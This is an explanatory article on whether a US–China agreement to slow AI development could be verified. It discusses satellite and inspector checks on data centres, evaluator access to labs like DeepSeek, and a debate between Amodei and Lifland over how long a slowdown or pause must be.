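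Even if both governments agreed to limit AI, each would have to check that the other was complying. Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the Cold War limits on missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The newspaper cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance.

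Inspectors might be able to check a limit on very large data centres, since Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger partly from satellite images. Smuggled chips and compute rented in third countries would be harder to find, and better algorithms will reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Inspectors would have to go inside a data centre to learn what it is being used for.

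Amodei proposes that American companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has committed to this. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to give foreigners such access to DeepSeek, since officials have reportedly screened investors before letting them meet the company's leaders. American companies would probably be just as unwilling to admit inspectors chosen by the Chinese government. Each government could appoint its own evaluators, but then each would have to trust the other's.

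How much these obstacles matter depends on how long a slowdown has to be. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are necessary, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. A seven-month lead covers more than half of the time needed for full precautions if they take one year, but only about an eighth if they take five.

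Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again argues that developers can reduce the risks by building AI carefully, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's plan would test directly whether China is racing, but the pause would use up part of the American lead.
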